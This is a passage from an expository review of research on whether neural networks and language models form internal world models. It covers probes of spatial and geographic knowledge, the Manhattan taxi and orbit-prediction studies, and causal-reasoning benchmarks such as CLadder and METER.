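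*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B on three such tasks. In the first, the model had to combine relations, such as working out where A is relative to C if A is left of B and B is above C. In the second, it had to give an orientation after a series of turns, and in the third, a position after a series of moves. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

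Probes on Llama-3-8B-Instruct recovered the unstated relative position (R² of 0.38) and the final position (0.39), but not orientation (about zero). Results for the instruction-tuned Qwen model were similar on relative position (0.37) and orientation. Qwen chose the right answer in English 49 per cent of the time for relations, 62 per cent for final positions and 28 per cent for orientation, which is near chance. Llama got no more than 4 per cent right on any task, which is far below chance, so it probably often failed to answer in the required form.

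An and colleagues conclude that the spatial information is real but fragmented. It peaks in the middle layers and fades before the output, which they interpret as a failure to carry it through to the answer. It could also fade because a network that has already selected an answer no longer needs the coordinates. Still, an R² below 0.4 in a small artificial world is far from the nearly perfect board recovered from Othello-GPT.

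Pan, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?*, tested 13 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5-Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-Flash, on descriptions of 100 simulated homes in eight languages. The questions ranged from where an object is to how a room looks from another viewpoint. For a viewpoint question, a model might have to work out that a lamp to the north is on the left of an observer facing east. In every language where a model scored above 40 per cent on the simplest questions, it scored less than half as high on viewpoint questions. In English, DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell from about 89 per cent to about 23 per cent. Scores on questions about what had changed after someone moved things were between the two.

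Pan and colleagues also gave the text-only test to a small group of people, who got none of the viewpoint questions right in any of the eight languages and scored about 41 per cent on the questions about changes. Pan and colleagues attribute these scores to the limits of working memory. People certainly have spatial models, so failure on these questions can't show that a language model lacks one. The result fits the view that people and models find the same problems hard, like the compass problems in Studdiford and Lupyan's experiment. Asking DeepSeek-V4-Flash to reason step by step raised its viewpoint score by 32 percentage points, although the same instruction lowered Qwen2.5-7B's by 16.

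### Asking models about real places

Researchers can also ask a model questions to find out what it can do with its geographic knowledge. Decoupes and Guille (2026), in *Determinants of Geographic Information Quality in Large Language Models*, asked Llama, Mistral and Qwen2.5 models for the coordinates of the 1,000 most populous towns in France. The best, Mistral-Small-24B, was wrong by 87 km on average. Mainland France is nearly 1,000 km from north to south, so a model could not get this close by knowing only that the towns are in France. But encyclopedias list these coordinates, and a model could have memorised them one by one.

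Some Mistral and Llama models gave longitudes for towns in Brittany that were roughly the right size but lacked the minus sign, which put the towns east of Greenwich instead of west. These models have much of the information but output it incorrectly, so a wrong answer doesn't always mean that the model's internal map is wrong.

The blog post *how does a blind model see the earth* describes a test in which memorised lists help less. The model is given the coordinates of points spread evenly over the globe, most of which have no town, and must reply "land" or "water" for each. The replies together form a map. Willison (2025), in a note with the same title, picks out the map from Gemini 2.5 Flash as one of the better results. Few of these exact questions can have appeared in the training text, so the model must generalise somewhat from known coordinates to unfamiliar ones to produce a recognisable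 map. The test doesn't show how the model does this, and coastlines are coarse features.

Newer models do much worse at the scale of a city. In *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B coordinates in Los Angeles and London and asked for descriptions of the surroundings. They scored the answers by their similarity to descriptions from Airbnb listings. Without further training, gpt-oss and Qwen scored below listings picked at random, and Gemma scored only slightly above them. The comparison is a little unfair because a random listing already has the right style, but the results give no sign that the models have a detailed street map.

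Chu and colleagues then trained the models on listings from some parts of each city and tested them on others. Models that received coordinates as ordinary text were best at recalling the listings they had trained on. In the withheld areas, models did better when each location was given as a list of numbers, with similar lists for nearby places. Text coordinates work well as unique labels for memorised places, but two neighbouring points can differ in several digits, so the model has to learn that they are close. This supports the view that language models learn associations more readily than spatial structure, at least when the training data are limited to a few neighbourhoods.

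Someone with a map can also tell that if one district is east of another, the second is west of the first. Radouane, Moreno and Tamine (2026), in *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models*, tested this kind of consistency with questions about direction, distance and borders between 506 electoral wards in English cities. Llama-3.1-8B answered 55 per cent of the yes-or-no questions correctly, but got both a question and its opposite right only 26 per cent of the time. Random guessing would get both right 25 per cent of the time. Qwen3-1.7B almost never got both right, which means it usually gave the same answer to a question and its opposite.

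Llama did better when given three options, reaching 72 per cent, and reasoning before answering raised Qwen3-8B's consistency on yes-or-no questions from 11 to 41 per cent. Some of the errors also come from vague questions. The models weren't told that the test counted wards as "close" if they were less than 48 km apart, and Llama's answers to yes-or-no questions imply a limit of about 17 km. The wards are obscure and none of these models has more than about eight billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about the largest current systems.

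*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) tests whether networks can add new places to a map they have already learned. Small networks first learned seven geometric tasks based on the coordinates of 5,075 real cities, then were trained further on 100 invented cities in "Atlantis". If a network used one map for every task, a new city learned through one task should be usable in the others. But when the further training included certain tasks, the new cities did not properly join the existing map, and the network generalised worse. Even with training data computed from exact coordinates, a much easier start than ordinary text, a readable map does not guarantee that a network will use it for places it learns about later.

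## Whether accurate prediction brings the underlying mechanism with it

A network can learn where places are without learning how the streets connect them. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested whether networks learn the streets of Manhattan from directions alone. They generated routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides on a street graph with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave the two end points, then compass directions such as "N, NW, E", then a marker for arrival. The network had to predict the next direction. The data didn't specify where any intersection was or which intersections were neighbours.

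The researchers trained three networks, each on a different set of routes. The first set contained the shortest route for each ride. The second also contained shortest routes, but with street lengths varied at random to imitate traffic. The third contained random walks. All three networks chose a legal turn almost 100 per cent of the time. The first network found the true shortest route for 97 per cent of new pairs of start and end points.

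Legal turns are weaker evidence that a network has learned a map than they seem. In a game where players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until all the columns are full, a program that ignores the board and picks a column at random will make a legal move more than 99 per cent of the time, because columns are rarely full. Vafa and colleagues therefore tested whether a network accepts the same continuations after two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, as it should if its map is accurate. A perfect map would score 1. Networks trained on shortest routes scored 0.10, those trained on varied shortest routes 0.05, and those trained on random walks 0.50.

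They also introduced detours by replacing some of the network's moves with random legal ones, always leaving a possible way to the destination. These are the shares of rides that the networks still completed legally:

| Moves replaced | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 1% | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| 75% | 0.00 | 0.74 |

When the replacement was always the move to which the network gave the lowest probability, the random-walk network's score at 75 per cent fell to 0.51. Vafa and colleagues then drew the street map implied by 6,400 of this network's routes. It contained nonexistent flyovers and streets that ran in a different direction from their labels. A control map, drawn from correct routes with random errors added at the same rate, looked much more like Manhattan. They concluded that the networks were very far from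 recovering the true street map.

### Inside the taxi network

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map in the random-walk network's activations. At one layer, they could identify the taxi's current intersection at least 90 per cent of the time for 99.6 per cent of intersections.

They also showed that the network uses this information. In each trial, the taxi was one move from its destination. The researchers edited the activations to replace its position with another intersection, also one move from the destination but in a different direction. The network chose the correct turn for the new position in 93 per cent of 200 trials. It never did so without the edit, and did so in 8 per cent of trials when the edit used random intersections. The activations also represented streets. When the researchers inserted an intersection and then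 a legal move, the activations shifted most towards the correct next intersection for 77 per cent of streets.

The strange map arose because the network's signal for the taxi's position sometimes weakened. The network represents more than 4,500 intersections with overlapping patterns of activations, so when the signal for the current position weakens, the pattern for another intersection can dominate, and the network outputs a turn that is legal at that other intersection. The signal becomes much weaker when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination. In ordinary rides, 0.1 per cent of situations met both conditions, compared with 5.4 per cent in the test used to draw the map. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct position signal after every move, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent. Success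 on the detour test rose only from 63 to 72 per cent, so a weak position signal explains only part of that failure.

The original conclusion is better supported for the other two networks. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13 per cent of intersections in the network trained on shortest routes and 17 per cent in the one trained on varied shortest routes. Both networks represented the direction of the destination, which is enough to choose sensible turns on a familiar kind of route, but they almost never completed a ride with detours. The random-walk network had more training data, 4.7 billion tokens, but quantity is unlikely to be the main reason for the difference, because the network trained on varied routes was the same size and had 1.7 billion tokens. A more likely explanation is that random walks leave each intersection by every street, while shortest routes give the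 network little reason to learn the streets they don't use.

### The inductive bias probe

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, proposed a test that needs only a network's answers, not its activations. They train the network further on a small new dataset (fine-tuning) and observe how it generalises. If the network has a model of the world, its generalisations should follow the states of that world.

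In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), Vafa compares one of the test worlds to a frog moving along a row of lily pads and calling out "right", "left" or "stay" with each move. A network first learns to predict the next call. The researchers then give every pad a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 sequences of calls, each marked with the label of the pad where the frog ends up. The copy labels new sequences. They repeat this with 100 sets of random labels, starting from the original network each time.

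Let φ(x) be the pad where sequence x ends, and m_D(x) the label that the network gives x after fine-tuning on dataset D. The probe yields two scores, averaged over datasets and pairs of sequences:

R-IB = P( m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′) )

D-IB = 1 − P( m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) )

R-IB measures how often sequences that end in the same state get the same label, and D-IB measures how often sequences that end in different states get different labels.

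Suppose the frog starts on pad 1. The sequences R and RRL both end on pad 2, while RR and RRRL both end on pad 3. Two pads can have four combinations of labels. A network that had learned the pads would label each sequence by its pad, which gives an R-IB of 1. Its D-IB would be 0.5, because the two pads have the same label in half of the combinations. Now take a network that pays attention only to the last call:

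| Labels of pads 2 and 3 | R | RRL | RR | RRRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Sequences that end on the same pad agree in two of the four rows, so R-IB is 0.5. Of the 16 comparisons between sequences that end on different pads, 12 agree and 4 differ, so D-IB is 0.25. Both scores are necessary because a network that always answered 0 would have a perfect R-IB but a D-IB of 0. Vafa and colleagues rescale their results so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model.

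### Lily pads and Othello boards

They tested five types of network, including transformers, the type behind most language models, and LSTMs, an older type that processes one token at a time and carries a memory forward. These are the results for five pads and for Othello, where the state is the whole board:

| Network | Pads, R-IB | Pads, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
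| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, untrained | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, trained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

The networks did well with two or three pads and worse with more, although their top prediction was still legal every time with five pads. In Othello, learning to predict moves did not raise the transformer's R-IB and lowered its D-IB.

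Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks group together boards that allow the same next moves. Consistent with this, the trained transformer's D-IB was lower for pairs of different boards with the same legal moves (0.46) than for those with different legal moves (0.63). A network fine-tuned to reproduce the board often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with the correct legal moves.

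These results seem to conflict with the earlier experiments, in which researchers read and edited the Othello board in a network's activations. But a network that represents the board square by square could still do badly on random labels, because it would tend to treat two boards that differ by one disc alike, and their labels can be opposite. On a more natural task, judging which colour has more discs, the transformer trained to predict moves was right 96 per cent of the time after fine-tuning, compared with 75 per cent for an untrained one. Learning to predict moves had therefore taught it something about the board that it could use on another task. The R-IB score is harder to reconcile with the earlier experiments, since a network that relied on the board should give the same answers when different orders of moves lead to the same board.

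The taxi network groups its states in a similar way. For 91 per cent of intersections, the activations most resemble the average for intersections with the same legal turns. The network still distinguishes almost every intersection from the others, so grouping by legal turns doesn't mean the finer detail is missing. Beckmann and colleagues found that this grouping even limits errors when the network loses track of its location, because a turn that is legal at the wrong intersection is usually legal at the right one too.

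### Planets without gravity

In the 17th century, Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Newton later explained the orbits with a law of gravitation that also applies to cannonballs and tides. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network trained to predict orbits also learns the law of gravitation.

A transformer with 109 million parameters was trained on 10 million simulated solar systems, each given as a list of the planets' coordinates at regular intervals. Its predictions on new systems had an R² above 0.9999. Its squared error when predicting a hundred steps ahead was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet had not moved.

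The researchers then fine-tuned the network to predict the force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. For our own solar system they supplied 1 per cent of the true forces, and the network's predictions for the rest were poor. A simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities got the forces right from the same examples, so there was enough information to learn from.

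Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the network on forces in thousands of other solar systems and used a program to search for a short formula that fitted its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of the predictions, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). It found Newton's law every time when given the simple method's predictions. Vafa and colleagues describe the network as behaving as if it had a different law for each sample. However, all five samples came from the same fine-tuned network, so a more cautious reading is that no short formula fits its predictions and the program found a different accidental match each time.

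A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so the network could not have inferred that mass from the coordinates. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two known forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data, which left only the distance to account for. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, which can be inferred from the bodies' motion. In the formula that best fitted this network's predictions, the force decreased exponentially with distance, which is also wrong.

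### Ellipses or forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to three choices Vafa and colleagues had made in setting up the network and its data. The most basic was to use tokens for coordinates. They had divided each axis, from −50 to 50 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, into 7,000 intervals and made each one a separate token. A network trained this way starts with no information about which intervals are close together and has to learn it from the data, which the published network had not fully done. When Liu and colleagues tried to read the coordinates from the vectors it had learned for these tokens, the R² was only 0.86, and a circular orbit turned into four blurred clouds. A network that represents positions this poorly can't calculate distances accurately, let alone forces.

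In smaller experiments with simple waves, they found that the unexplained share of the variation followed the rule

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of different tokens and D the number of tokens in the training data. Doubling V makes the map about 2.5 times worse, and it takes about 2.2 times as much data to make up for it.

Using the coordinates as plain numbers avoids this problem but creates another. The network builds each prediction on its previous ones, so small errors accumulate until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. Liu and colleagues prevented this by adding random noise to the earlier positions during training, so the network learned to handle imperfect input. With a suitable amount of noise, networks that used plain numbers predicted better than those that used tokens, regardless of the amount of training data.

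These networks still did not represent forces precisely. That took a further change, to the number of earlier positions available to the network. Under Newton's laws, the next position depends only on the last two:

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − GM Δt² r(t) / |r(t)|³

Here r is the planet's position relative to the sun, M is the sun's mass and Δt is the time between observations. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last is the pull of the sun. Liu and colleagues trained networks with different limits on how far back they could look, and used probes to search their activations for forces and for the dimensions of the ellipse:

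| Earlier positions available | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

A network given only two positions can't fit an ellipse, so it has to calculate something like the force, while a network given a hundred can fit the ellipse and continue along it. The long-context networks also predicted more accurately, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. In this case, the networks that predicted better represented the mechanism less precisely.

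Liu and colleagues' reply does not fully answer the original experiment. GM is always 1 in their simulations, so the force depends only on the planet's position. Vafa and colleagues gave their suns different masses, and two positions would not be enough to tell a heavy sun from a light one. Liu and colleagues' evidence for forces also comes from probes rather than from fine-tuning on a new task.

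But Liu and colleagues show that Kepler's description of orbits is an alternative to both Newton's law and a collection of meaningless rules. Vafa and colleagues left out the planets' pull on one another, so every orbit in their data was an ellipse, and Kepler's description predicted the orbits as well as Newton's. It is also short, since a few numbers describe the whole orbit. The compression argument could therefore be right that prediction favours short descriptions but wrong that it favours the one physicists would choose.

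Liu, in *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, compares this to how people predict a ball's path without solving Newton's equations. He expects more varied tasks to favour Newton's law, because forces explain both elliptical and chaotic motion, while ellipses don't help with chaotic motion. This agrees with Richens and Everitt's theorem that an agent needs a causal model to cope with changes to its environment, but not to do well in a single environment. It also fits the taxi results, where the network trained on the most varied routes had the best map.

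### More than the next step requires

Sometimes a network represents more of the world than its task requires. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) describes small networks trained on random walks across a grid. Each walk must end at a fixed point after exactly 20 steps, and the network predicts the next step from up to seven earlier ones. The best prediction depends on where the walker is and how many steps remain. For example, suppose a walker must return to its starting point and is two squares to the right of it after six steps. Its next step is left with probability 0.33, right with probability 0.18, and up or down with probability 0.24 each.

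One version of the grid had obstacles that left only "up" and "down" possible at three positions. The probabilities for the next step were identical at all three, so a network could treat them as one place without losing accuracy on that step. The transformers still represented them differently. After the first stage of processing, the activations almost entirely represented the walker's average displacement and the time elapsed, and these activations were nearly the same with or without obstacles. Later stages turned this information into probabilities for the particular grid.

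The transformers seem to do this because an attention head can easily average all the moves so far, and the average contains the walker's position. LSTMs and similar networks predicted equally well, and probes could read position and time from their activations too, but mixed with other information instead of in a separate stage. As with the orbits, a network's design affected how it represented the world even when the predictions were equally good. The experiments did not test whether the separate stage helps when the rules of the grid change, which is where a better world model should make a difference.

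### From small networks to language models

Most of these networks learned from a single kind of data. Language models learn from text about almost everything, including Newton's law, so they may have less trouble discovering a mechanism than applying it to a case where nobody has named it.

Vafa and colleagues gave three reasoning models (OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's coordinates at 450 points in time and the size of the force on it at ten of those points. They told the models that the planet was orbiting a sun at the origin, but called the forces only "outcomes". The models had to predict the remaining outcomes, with no limit on how long they could reason.

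Someone who thought of gravity could solve this with simple arithmetic. In the example prompt, the outcome is 2.908 × 10⁻⁵ when the planet is at (−26.06, −7.01). Multiplying by the squared distance from the sun, 728.3, gives 0.0212, and another known outcome gives the same number. At (−20.28, −15.66), where the squared distance is 656.5, the outcome must therefore be about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. Yet most of the models' predictions across five solar systems were poor. The formulas fitted to those predictions were also poor, though simpler than the purpose-trained network's. This was a small test, and much stronger models have since replaced all three. It also measured how well the models inferred a rule from data in a prompt, whereas the full probe involves fine-tuning each model a hundred times, which outsiders usually can't do with commercial models.

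The 2024 taxi study also tested language models on puzzles about three people in three seats. "Ann is in seat 1 and Bob is in seat 2" and "Bob is in seat 2 and Cy is in seat 3" leave the same single arrangement, so a model should accept the same further statements after either one. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had one solution but scored only 0.21 on this test of consistency. The highest score, 0.53, came from Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters. These models are older still, and the taxi network shows that a low score of this kind can come from a system that has the right map but doesn't always use it correctly.

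*Revisiting Causal Reasoning in Language Models through Controlled Synthetic Worlds* provides the closest link between small artificial worlds and language models. The researchers fine-tuned language models on text describing events in an invented world, which the models could not have read about before. The world had a known causal graph and yes-or-no rules. The models learned individual rules and could handle situations that were rare in the training data, as long as some examples were present. But they struggled to combine rules into new chains. For example, if a valve starts a pump and the pump lights a lamp, such a model might learn both rules and still fail to work out what opening the valve does to the lamp. The models also struggled to apply what they had learned to related tasks. The study concludes that they had learned local causal information without an accurate overall causal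 model.

Before fine-tuning, the models had already learned language and a great deal about ordinary causes, whereas the orbit network had to learn everything from a narrow set of data. The fine-tuned models' trouble with chains therefore suggests that larger networks can also predict well without having a reusable mechanism. But fine-tuning on one invented world is narrow training too, and a model may handle rules differently when they are in the prompt and it can reason through them step by step.

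Other parts of the small-network results depend on details that vary between systems. Few language models have a separate token for each of 7,000 positions, but they process numbers as text, which makes it harder for them to recognise that nearby coordinates are close. They also have very long contexts, and in the orbit experiments longer contexts favoured fitting a curve over calculating a force. However, their training data are far more varied than taxi routes or ellipses, and variety seemed to help most.

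The results apply most directly to networks that scientists train on a single kind of data, such as protein sequences or chemical structures, hoping that good predictions will lead to new principles. Researchers can compare what a network has learned about Manhattan with the real street map, but they have no equivalent to check against in these fields.

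## Whether right answers to causal questions come from causal reasoning

The most common way to test a language model's understanding of causation is to ask it questions and count the right answers. In 2023, Emre Kıcıman and colleagues reported that GPT-4 did well on everyday causal tasks, such as deciding whether altitude affects temperature or temperature affects altitude. A model can answer such a question by repeating what it has read, which would fit the causal parrots argument. Yu and Zhou note that researchers have cited GPT-4's lead over smaller models both as evidence of causal inference and as evidence of better pattern matching.

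Two other tests from 2023 were designed to separate reasoning from knowledge of familiar facts. In Corr2Cause, models were told which of several lettered variables were correlated and had to judge whether a causal claim followed. Most did little better than chance. CLadder, by Zhijing Jin and colleagues, tests whether models can calculate the answers to causal questions. A program chooses a causal graph, some probabilities and one of ten types of question, turns them into a short story, and computes the correct answer, which is always yes or no. The questions cover all three rungs of the ladder of causation. GPT-4 originally scored 62 per cent and LLaMA, an early open model from Meta, 44 per cent. Guessing would score about 50 per cent.

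Here is a question of this kind, with invented numbers. Smoking affects lung cancer only by leaving tar in the lungs. A trait that nobody has measured affects both whether people smoke and whether they get cancer. Half of all people smoke, and 90 per cent of smokers have tar deposits, compared with 10 per cent of non-smokers. These are the chances of cancer:

| | With tar | Without tar |
|---|---|---|
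| Smokers | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Non-smokers | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Would smoking raise the chance of cancer? The overall rates suggest the opposite, since they are 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.19 for smokers and 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.31 for non-smokers. But the unmeasured trait confounds this comparison. The causal graph offers a way round it, because smoking acts only through tar:

P(cancer | do(smoking = s)) = Σ_t P(t | s) Σ_s′ P(cancer | t, s′) P(s′)

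The inner sum gives the chance of cancer, which is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3 if everyone had tar and 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.2 if nobody did. The chance would therefore be 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.29 if everyone smoked and 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.21 if nobody did. Smoking raises the chance of cancer, so the answer is yes.

A model could also answer yes because it has read that smoking causes cancer. CLadder therefore includes stories with nonsense words and stories whose causal relationships contradict common sense. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 20 other evaluations that have used CLadder's data.

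### Three questions about one passage

CLadder supplies every number a model needs, but people usually have to work out causes from a narrative. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *METER*, tested this with 4,145 passages. In one, a man has a blocked coronary artery, and the damage to his heart muscle grows over the four hours before anyone treats it. One question asks what caused the poor blood supply. Another asks what would happen if doctors reopened the artery, and a third asks whether the damage would have been smaller if the initial screening had detected the blockage. Each question has five options, so guessing would give 20 per cent. These are the percentages of right answers without worked examples in the prompt:

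| | Finding the cause | Intervention | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.8 | 92.8 | 91.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5 | 81.9 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5 | 93.0 | 82.2 | 72.1 |
| Qwen3-Next, reasoning version | 90.4 | 77.5 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3-Next, ordinary version | 89.6 | 75.1 | 64.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 87.0 | 53.5 | 43.3 |

The models come close to human performance only at identifying the cause. The passages often state the cause outright, so this level tests reading comprehension more than association in Pearl's sense. On counterfactual questions, the best model scores 18 points below people.

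Comparing the two versions of Qwen3-Next gives the clearest measure of what reasoning adds. The reasoning version scores less than one point higher than the ordinary version at finding the cause, but six points higher on counterfactual questions. With worked examples in the prompt, it scores eight points higher on interventions and seven on counterfactuals. Also asking the ordinary version to reason step by step closes about half of the intervention gap and a third of the counterfactual gap.

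Models also make different mistakes at different levels. When Gemini 3 Flash chose the wrong cause, it picked a true but irrelevant detail from the passage 46 per cent of the time. On counterfactual questions, half of its wrong answers made claims that the passage did not support, and another quarter contradicted the passage or the question.

Some of the unsupported claims may come from knowledge instead of poor reasoning. A model that chooses "fewer patients will die" after reading about the blocked artery may be right about medicine, but METER counts the answer as wrong if the passage does not mention deaths. Li and colleagues also kept only cause-effect pairs that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a Qwen model all failed to link without reading the passage. This prevents models from answering from memory, but it selects cases where their background knowledge is unhelpful, so GPT-5 may compare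 less well with people than it would on ordinary passages.

WhatIfBench has 220 open-ended questions about the long-term consequences of a changed condition. It scores each answer on its chain of causes and on how much it covers. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 came first of six models with 64.6 points, ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.1. The models did better on scientific and technical questions, where the mechanisms are more stable. These scores depend heavily on what the graders expect a full answer to contain, so they are harder to interpret than a percentage of right answers. Newer models have since replaced the leaders on both tests.

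### Replacing "smoking" with X₁

Lower scores on hard questions don't show how a model gets the easier ones right. To find out whether familiar words help, Yu and Zhou used Caliper, which replaces names with symbols such as X₁ and leaves the causal problem unchanged. These are the average CLadder scores of five models with 3.8 to 14 billion parameters:

| Rung | Original words | Symbols | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
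| Association | 50.8% | 51.2% | −0.4 |
| Intervention | 61.8% | 54.2% | 7.6 |
| Counterfactual | 56.0% | 53.4% | 2.7 |

Nine larger models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Max, still lost 6.7 points on average on the intervention questions. The drop was largest for topics where people have strong expectations, at 21 points for vaccines and 12 for smoking. It almost disappeared in stories that already used nonsense words.

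This is good evidence that the models used familiar associations in their answers. Yu and Zhou go further and conclude that the models show little sign of causal reasoning without familiar words. They use the association questions as a control, because if symbols simply made any question harder to read, those scores should have fallen too. But the five models scored 50.8 per cent on association questions to begin with, which means they were already guessing and the symbols could hardly have lowered their scores.

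The models also had to answer with a single token. The question about smoking and tar takes eight multiplications, and a person who had to answer it at once would rely on what they knew about smoking. Yu and Zhou report that the gap persisted with prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning. However, their main comparison made even the largest models answer immediately, so it is a poor guide to what reasoning models can do. Clarke and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, with reasoning switched on, scored 94.1 per cent on CLadder stories with nonsense words and 94.7 per cent on newly generated stories with ordinary words.

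Caliper found larger drops on two tests of commonsense reasoning. The small models lost 27.0 points on CRASS, which covers what would have happened if something had been different, and 11.1 points on e-CARE, which covers everyday causes and effects. The nine larger models lost 29.6 and 18.0 points. But these questions do not come with a causal graph, and Yu and Zhou replaced every noun in them with a symbol. Suppose a man drops a glass on a stone floor, and the question is what would have happened if he had dropped it on a pillow. After the replacement, X₁ drops X₂ on X₃, and the question is what would have happened if X₁ had dropped X₂ on X₄. Nobody could answer that, because the nouns carried the information about what breaks. The drop on such questions shows that models, like people, need to know what the objects are.

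### What simple rules can achieve on CLadder

Recent models' high scores on CLadder could come from learned patterns rather than causal reasoning. Clarke and colleagues used CLadder's program to generate 9,866 new questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 55.5 per cent of them correctly, GPT-4 71.0 per cent, and GPT-5.5 with reasoning 94.7 per cent. The models could not have memorised the answers to new questions, but thousands of earlier CLadder questions have been public since 2023, and a model trained on them could have learned patterns that the program repeats.

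To find out how many questions can be answered from such patterns, Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a large set of simple decision trees that vote on the answer. Its inputs included the length of the question, whether it contained "increase" or "decrease", whether the first probability was larger than the second, and the products of some of the probabilities. It answered 86.8 per cent of new questions correctly. Four open language models with 3 to 32 billion parameters scored between 52 and 64 per cent before fine-tuning, and more than 94 per cent after fine-tuning on 16,000 CLadder questions.

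Clarke and colleagues conclude that the most likely explanation for the best models' scores is that they learned superficial patterns from CLadder data. Their results for individual types of question make this less convincing:

| Type of question | Random forest | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning | GPT-5.5, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect of a treatment | 96.8% | 97.4% | 99.1% | 99.6% |
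| Effect on those who got the treatment | 99.0% | 84.1% | 88.3% | 88.6% |
| Whether one cause of an event affects another | 100.0% | 73.1% | 69.7% | 94.5% |
| Overall chance of an event | 93.8% | 90.2% | 98.8% | 98.9% |
| Counterfactuals with fixed rules | 48.6% | 72.2% | 93.4% | 94.0% |
| All ten types | 86.8% | 84.4% | 93.5% | 94.7% |

The questions about two causes of one event are the easiest to answer with a shortcut. The two causes are always independent, so the answer to "Does X affect Y?" is always no, whatever the numbers. A model that had learned CLadder's patterns should find these questions trivial, but GPT-5.6 Sol got only about 70 per cent right, and GPT-5.2 got 58.6 per cent even with reasoning.

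Counterfactual questions with fixed rules show the opposite pattern. Suppose an alarm sounds if there is smoke or if somebody presses a button, and today there was smoke but nobody pressed the button. Would the alarm have sounded without the smoke? The random forest did no better than chance on these questions, but both models got about 94 per cent right with reasoning, and 72 and 70 per cent without it. There may be shortcuts that the random forest's features missed, but reasoning at length should help much more with working out an answer than with recognising a familiar pattern.

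The scores have also risen with models' release dates, which Clarke and colleagues see as consistent with growing exposure to CLadder. But newer models are also better at most kinds of reasoning, so the trend alone can't separate the effect of exposure from that of ability.

### When comparing two numbers is enough

One pattern Clarke and colleagues found is in questions about the average effect of a treatment. Many of these questions give the chance of recovery without the treatment and then with it, and ask whether the treatment would raise that chance. Comparing the first two numbers and checking whether the question says "increase" or "decrease" gives the right answer almost every time, even when the question contains up to seven probabilities. They call this method superficial because it ignores the causal graph.

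But without confounding,

P(recovery | do(treatment)) = P(recovery | treatment)

and comparing the two numbers is then the correct method. It can also work with confounding if both numbers describe the same kind of patient, such as the mild cases in the earlier hospital example.

Comparing the overall rates fails on questions like the one about smoking and tar, where those rates have the wrong order. Since the comparison almost always works in CLadder, the program that generates the questions must rarely produce such cases. A model that checks the graph before comparing will therefore get nearly the same score as one that always compares. CLadder scores can't show which method a model uses, which is a serious fault in a test of causal reasoning, but this is no reason to think the cruder method is more likely. A better test would consist mainly of questions where the two methods give different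 answers.

The same objection applies to some of the other patterns. When two independent causes share an effect, neither cause affects the other. Clarke and colleagues count reading this from the graph as a shortcut, but it is what a causal reasoner should do. Other patterns are harder to defend as causal reasoning. In CLadder's easy questions, the story alone often reveals whether an effect is positive or negative, so the numbers aren't needed.

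### Deleting the graph and the numbers

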